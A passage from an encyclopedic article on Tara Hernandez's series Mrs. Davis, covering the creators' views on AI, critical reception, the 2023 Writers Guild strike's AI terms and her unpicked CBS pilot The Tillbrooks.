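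He isn't sure that Simone was right, either. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Director Discusses the Finale's Roller Coaster Ending*, he said he loved not knowing. The series had set the AI up as the enemy, and he thought it was clever that viewers wouldn't be shouting for Simone to turn it off when the moment came.

### What Hernandez has said, and what others said beside her

Hernandez has said much less about technology than Lindelof has, and mostly about why people want it. Culturess' *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof use Mrs. Davis to question human connection* paraphrases her as saying that talking by phone during the pandemic didn't necessarily cure people's isolation. She hoped technology might bring people joy, and she also spoke in Broadcasting & Cable of a "collective fear of technology." In SlashFilm, she preferred to describe the series as an adventure, because "faith versus technology"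 could just as easily mean something heavy like *The Terminator*.

ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Hernandez told the Los Angeles Times that she and Lindelof had worried that the world "could get to this place," but she hadn't expected real AI to catch up just as the series came out.

Hernandez explained the Buffalo Wild Wings twist mainly as a joke. She told SYFY WIRE that it was funny to find a "corporate entity" behind the AI instead of a powerful figure like Max Headroom, the computer-generated television host of the 1980s. Lindelof drew a more serious point from it, telling Connolly that people fear technology as if it were Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*, but corporations always make these algorithms "in order to sell us something." He had a similar first reaction to the idea of an app that would tell people what to do. He told the Los Angeles Times that he wouldn't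 trust it because every app on his phone was trying to sell him things.

Lindelof also asked why an AI would want to kill anyone. He complained to WVXU that fictional AIs immediately go for the nuclear codes, and suggested that an AI might want what people want, "to be seen and to be loved." That idea didn't entirely comfort him, and in the Golden Globes article he asked whether technology could become better than parents or friends at making people feel seen, and whether that would be good. He told Dunlap that some of the writers had built AI systems themselves and that the writers' room swung between excitement and worry. By March 2023 he was more worried than when they started.

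Lindelof was also the most open about wanting an off switch. He told the Los Angeles Times that Simone was a way of imagining someone who could decide whether to leave such an AI running, and that he hoped she would turn it off. He compared this to losing cellphone reception, which brings ten minutes of panic and then relief. He doubted that AI could be truly creative, since it could never taste a cheeseburger. Hernandez added that the world's best cheeseburger already existed and came from In-N-Out. Lindelof didn't reject AI altogether, though, and thought ChatGPT could be a useful tool.

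Harris was calmer. In the Motion Picture Association's *"Mrs. Davis" Director Owen Harris on Pitting a Nun vs. Artificial Intelligence*, he said that neither creator had intended to attack technology or religion. He had tried ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney and was impressed but slightly concerned, particularly about people's livelihoods. He told TVLine that people should remember where an AI's answers come from and stay in control of it. He also said there was "no point trying to regulate it" in the hope that it would go away.

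That opinion is Harris's alone, and Hernandez doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about regulating AI or about AI safety as a field. The closest she came was telling Johnston, in *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*, that people have a powerful device at their fingertips and "have to be careful how we use it," since they might use it against each other. She added that it could also keep making them better.

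## Reception, the 2023 writers' strike and Hernandez's later work

Peacock released the first four episodes of *Mrs. Davis* on April 20, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and added one a week until the finale on May 18. Most critics liked it. That summer, Rotten Tomatoes counted 92% of 59 reviews as favorable, and Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, had it at 78 out of 100 from 23 reviews. Metacritic's score is lower partly because Rotten Tomatoes can count a review as favorable even if the critic has many complaints.

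TV Guide's reviewer found the series "exhilaratingly weird" and thought it nearly lost its audience a few times early on but won them back. One joke, evidently the restaurant reveal, kept the reviewer happy for weeks. The New Republic's *“Mrs. Davis” Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* was just as warm, and its critic thought there had never been anything quite like the show.

The Spool's critic was the harshest, enjoying many of the jokes but finding the series "in desperate need of depth that it never achieves." Tallerico, writing for RogerEbert.com, complained more mildly that the series kept raising ideas and then drifting to the next, though he was glad someone on television was raising them. The critic in TheWrap's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Review* felt "both thrillingly and frustratingly" that the creators were working without a net. Hernandez had wanted to have an ending before pitching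 the series, partly to avoid giving that impression.

Rowles (2023), in *The Joyfully Bonkers 'Mrs. Davis' Finale Is the Anti-Algorithm*, liked what had bothered The Spool's critic. He loved the series because it didn't take itself seriously or try to answer big religious and philosophical questions. He also greatly admires Lindelof's earlier dramas about death and grief, so his praise doesn't simply reflect a preference for light television.

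### AI, faith or family

Critics also disagreed about what the series was about. The obvious subject is AI, and a Primetimer critic thought the series offered a new idea about it, that AI "will suck." On this reading, the danger is a boring, clichéd technology that coddles people. The critic traced the idea to the late Mark Fisher, who used "boring dystopia" to describe the vague unease that modern conveniences can produce.

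Collins, in *“Mrs. Davis” thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*, liked the finale for similar reasons. Joy, the programmer, insists that the AI is an "it" and that algorithms are just code, and Collins thought people needed to hear this in 2023, when technology companies were promoting AI as something that learns, grows and has experiences. Johnston went further and took the finale to mean that AI isn't the looming threat people think it is. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the series, in which the AI, though only code, runs most people's lives and has persuaded some of them to accept a date of death.

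The Los Angeles Times columnist saw the series as being about the right to refuse a technology. He compared Simone's side to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and reported that Hernandez and Lindelof both responded enthusiastically to the comparison. Lindelof said he thought the Luddites had wanted relief and a reconnection with nature and one another, and that people now hunger for the same power to say no.

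Other critics focused more on religion. The Time review treats the AI as a substitute for a higher power, in a story about how faith and morality survive when other beliefs have replaced organized religion. Reason's *Mrs. Davis Tests the Limits of Science and Faith* (2024) raises the question of when an advanced algorithm starts to resemble people's idea of God. The New Republic connects AI and religion through Simone, a nun who refuses to call the AI by a name because she thinks it is sacrilege to treat a computer as a person.

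The reviewer for Angelus News, a Catholic outlet, was frustrated that the series didn't follow through on the question it raised, but praised its joyous picture of life in a religious community. The reviewer also praised its attempt to take the idea of a nun as the bride of Christ seriously, even if the writers might not know the Christian tradition of mystical marriage. Hernandez had set out to write joyful nuns, and she seems to have succeeded with this reviewer.

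Russell wrote that the series "isn't really about AI, nor is it really about the church." A Primetimer piece on the finale focuses instead on mothers and creators. Joy doesn't consider herself the AI's mother, and if she ever was one, she gave up that role long ago. Reading the series as a family story fits Hernandez's plan to build toward Simone's last scene with Celeste, but Celeste speaks for the AI in that scene, so it would be odd to leave technology out entirely.

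### One Emmy nomination and no second season

On May 9, 2023, nine days before its finale, *Mrs. Davis* moved from the drama category at the Emmys to the limited series category. The move may have been tactical, since the drama contenders that year included the last season of *Succession*.

The switch to limited series didn't rule out more episodes. *The White Lotus* had won as a limited series in 2022 and then returned as a drama, and TheWrap reported at the time that a second season of *Mrs. Davis* was still possible. But by May 22, TVLine reported that there were no plans for one, and none has followed. Hernandez had planned the season to work on its own, so the lack of a second isn't necessarily a failure, but it isn't clear whether Peacock would have wanted another.

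Mrs. Davis received one Emmy nomination, for the sound editing of its first episode. The Television Critics Association nominated it as a new program and in the category for movies, miniseries and specials, and nominated Gilpin for her performance. She also received nominations from the Independent Spirit Awards and the Critics' Choice Super Awards. The series was nominated for a Saturn Award, which honors science fiction, fantasy and horror, and for an Astra TV Award. It won none of these awards, and none of the nominations was for writing.

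### Titles by Larry Bel-Air

According to the Golden Globes article, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed an algorithm to generate the series' episode titles, and the production then corrupted them so that they would sound less human. One title was "A Great Place to Drink to Gain Control of Your Drink." Some reviewers nonetheless praised the series as something no machine could have thought of.

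The student was probably Jonny Sun, one of the series' writers. An IMDb trivia entry names him and cites an interview with Hernandez and Lindelof in The Hollywood Reporter. Users write IMDb's trivia, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm*, in which Weiss credits the program to the writers' room. Weiss calls the program rudimentary and says it apparently named itself "Larry Bel-Air" for reasons nobody understood.

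Lindelof described the rules a little differently. According to Looper, he said at the South by Southwest festival in March 2023 that the writers had agreed to stick to whatever the program produced as long as it was appropriate. If they did, they can't also have altered the titles to make them stranger. He may have left out a step to make a better story. He also said that the program had trouble understanding what a title was, so it's hard to tell whether the program produced the mock German title of episode 2, "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung," or somebody altered its output.

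The writers had finished all the scripts by the time ChatGPT became famous. Hernandez was grateful, because otherwise, she said, "we wouldn't have gotten anything done." Lindelof seemed relieved that chatbots looked like "idiots" as soon as anyone asked them to do something outside their programming. He said this in March 2023, and chatbots have become far more capable since then.

Hernandez and Lindelof also used an image generator to promote the series. NPR's *Striking Hollywood scribes ponder AI in the writer's room* describes a video in which they generated pictures by typing prompts such as "nun," "epic adventure" and "resistance." Del Barco played an excerpt on the radio in *Striking movie and TV writers worry that they will be replaced*. In it, Hernandez describes Simone to the image generator as "an awesome renegade nun who rides a motorcycle," and Lindelof adds that she should wear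 a helmet. Del Barco, who was reporting on writers on strike partly because of AI, presented this as an example of writers embracing it as a tool.

### What the Writers Guild won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike on May 2, 2023, between the releases of the fifth and sixth episodes of *Mrs. Davis*. Pay and AI were both large parts of the dispute. According to The National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023), the guild wanted a person to write all "literary material," which includes scripts and outlines. It also wanted to keep AI from writing "source material," meaning anything a writer might adapt, such as a book. NPR reported that the guild also demanded that companies not train AI on writers' work.

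The studios turned the proposal down and offered annual meetings about the technology. They also pointed out that the contract already defined writers as people, so a machine couldn't get a writing credit. This didn't address the more immediate worry about money. Lanett Tachel, a television writer on the picket line, told NPR that writers were "not here to rewrite a machine" and that studios might hire fewer of them, just to fix up what a machine had produced.

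The two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, and DLA Piper (2023) gives September 27 as the day writers could return to work. The strike had lasted 148 days. On AI, the guild got much of what it had asked for:

| What the guild wanted | What the 2023 contract did |
|---|---|
| People, not AI, write scripts and outlines | AI isn't a writer, and its text isn't literary material |
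| No source material written by AI | Unpublished AI text doesn't count as source material |
| No training on writers' work | Left open, with the guild reserving the right to object |

A studio can still generate a screenplay with AI and hand it to a writer, but the contract removes most of the reasons to do so. The WGA's guide for members explains that a company can't pay only a rewrite fee for fixing an AI-generated screenplay, because the human counts as the first writer. That writer also can't lose separated rights, the extra rights that go to whoever originated a story, because of the AI draft. Fortune (2023) reported that companies must tell writers if AI produced any part of the material they hand over.

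Under the terms reported by LAist, writers can still use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. These rules would probably have allowed the title generator with the studio's permission, since the writers chose to build it. The guild did worst on AI training. It kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts was illegal or violated the contract, but the studios didn't agree that it was.

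These rules are still in place. The guild and the studios agreed to a new contract in April 2026, and guild members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It runs until May 1, 2030. According to the WGA's summary, the terms of the 2023 contract still apply unless the new one amends them. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes that summary as fairly light on AI, and its writer expected the subject to become more contentious over the next four years.

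Rowles, reviewing the finale in the third week of the strike, cited *Mrs. Davis* as proof that AI should never replace writers. He described the plot to ChatGPT, which replied that the story could be engaging but would need careful storytelling and well-developed characters. The exchange didn't test whether ChatGPT could invent such a plot. Hernandez doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the strike, and it would be a stretch to infer her position from a title generator or a promotional video.

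### From Regency to The Tillbrooks

Hernandez's next known project was a return to network comedy. TheWrap reported that CBS had ordered a pilot of *Regency*, a sitcom about an upper-middle-class family called the Tillbrooks in 19th-century England. Hernandez would write it and serve as an executive producer for Warner Bros. Television, and the show would compete for a place in the 2026–27 season. Like *The Big Bang Theory*, it was a multicamera comedy, a format usually filmed on a stage in front of an audience.

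The date of the order is uncertain, but late 2025 or January 2026 seems most likely, because TheWrap's report includes details of CBS's midseason schedule and refers to its February 2026 premieres as upcoming. CinemaBlend's *CBS Is Losing A Couple Comedies As The TV Season Wraps Up*, from April 2026, puts the announcement "nearly a year ago," which is probably wrong. CinemaBlend may have confused this order with the one for CBS's other comedy pilot, made in July 2025.

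The network changed the title to *The Tillbrooks*. Kate Walsh, from *Grey's Anatomy*, played the mother, Jocelyn, whom MySeries' *Kate Walsh to star in CBS comedy pilot The Tillbrooks* describes as a social climber who often bursts into song. Rhys Darby played her husband, Arthur. According to mxdwn's *CBS Comedy ‘Regency’ Welcomes Two New Cast Members*, Mia Challis played the younger daughter, Wilhelmina, who would rather climb a tree than go to a formal tea party. Hayley Griffith played the proper older daughter, Maureen, who comes home with her son and a scandalous secret.

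*The Tillbrooks* seemed to have a reasonable chance for a while. LatestLY reported that CBS was considering only one other pilot, *Eternally Yours*, about a vampire couple who have been married for 500 years. CinemaBlend confirms that CBS had *The Tillbrooks* produced, so the project got well beyond a script. AceShowbiz's *CBS Nears Final Decision on Pilots for 2026-27 Schedule Reveal* adds that the network had received both pilots and was testing them, but only one would get a slot.

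TheWrap's *‘Eternally Yours’ Vampire Comedy From ‘Ghosts’ Creators Gets Picked Up to Series* reported in April 2026, the week before CBS revealed its schedule, that the network had picked up *Eternally Yours*. TVLine's *CBS Orders Vampire Comedy Eternally Yours To Series* and C21Media confirm that CBS passed on *The Tillbrooks*. The decision left the network with three comedies instead of four.

CBS doesn't seem to have given a reason. *Eternally Yours* came from the creators of *Ghosts*, one of the network's most popular comedies, and CBS's own studio was making it, while *The Tillbrooks* belonged to Warner Bros. Ownership alone can't have been decisive, because CBS was also keeping another Warner Bros. comedy, the *Young Sheldon* spin-off *Georgie & Mandy's First Marriage*.

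There is no sign that another network or streaming service has picked up *The Tillbrooks* or that the pilot has been shown publicly. Hernandez does not appear to have announced any other projects since 2023. When CBS ordered the pilot, TheWrap still listed *Mrs. Davis* as her most recent work, and it remains the only series she has created that has been released.
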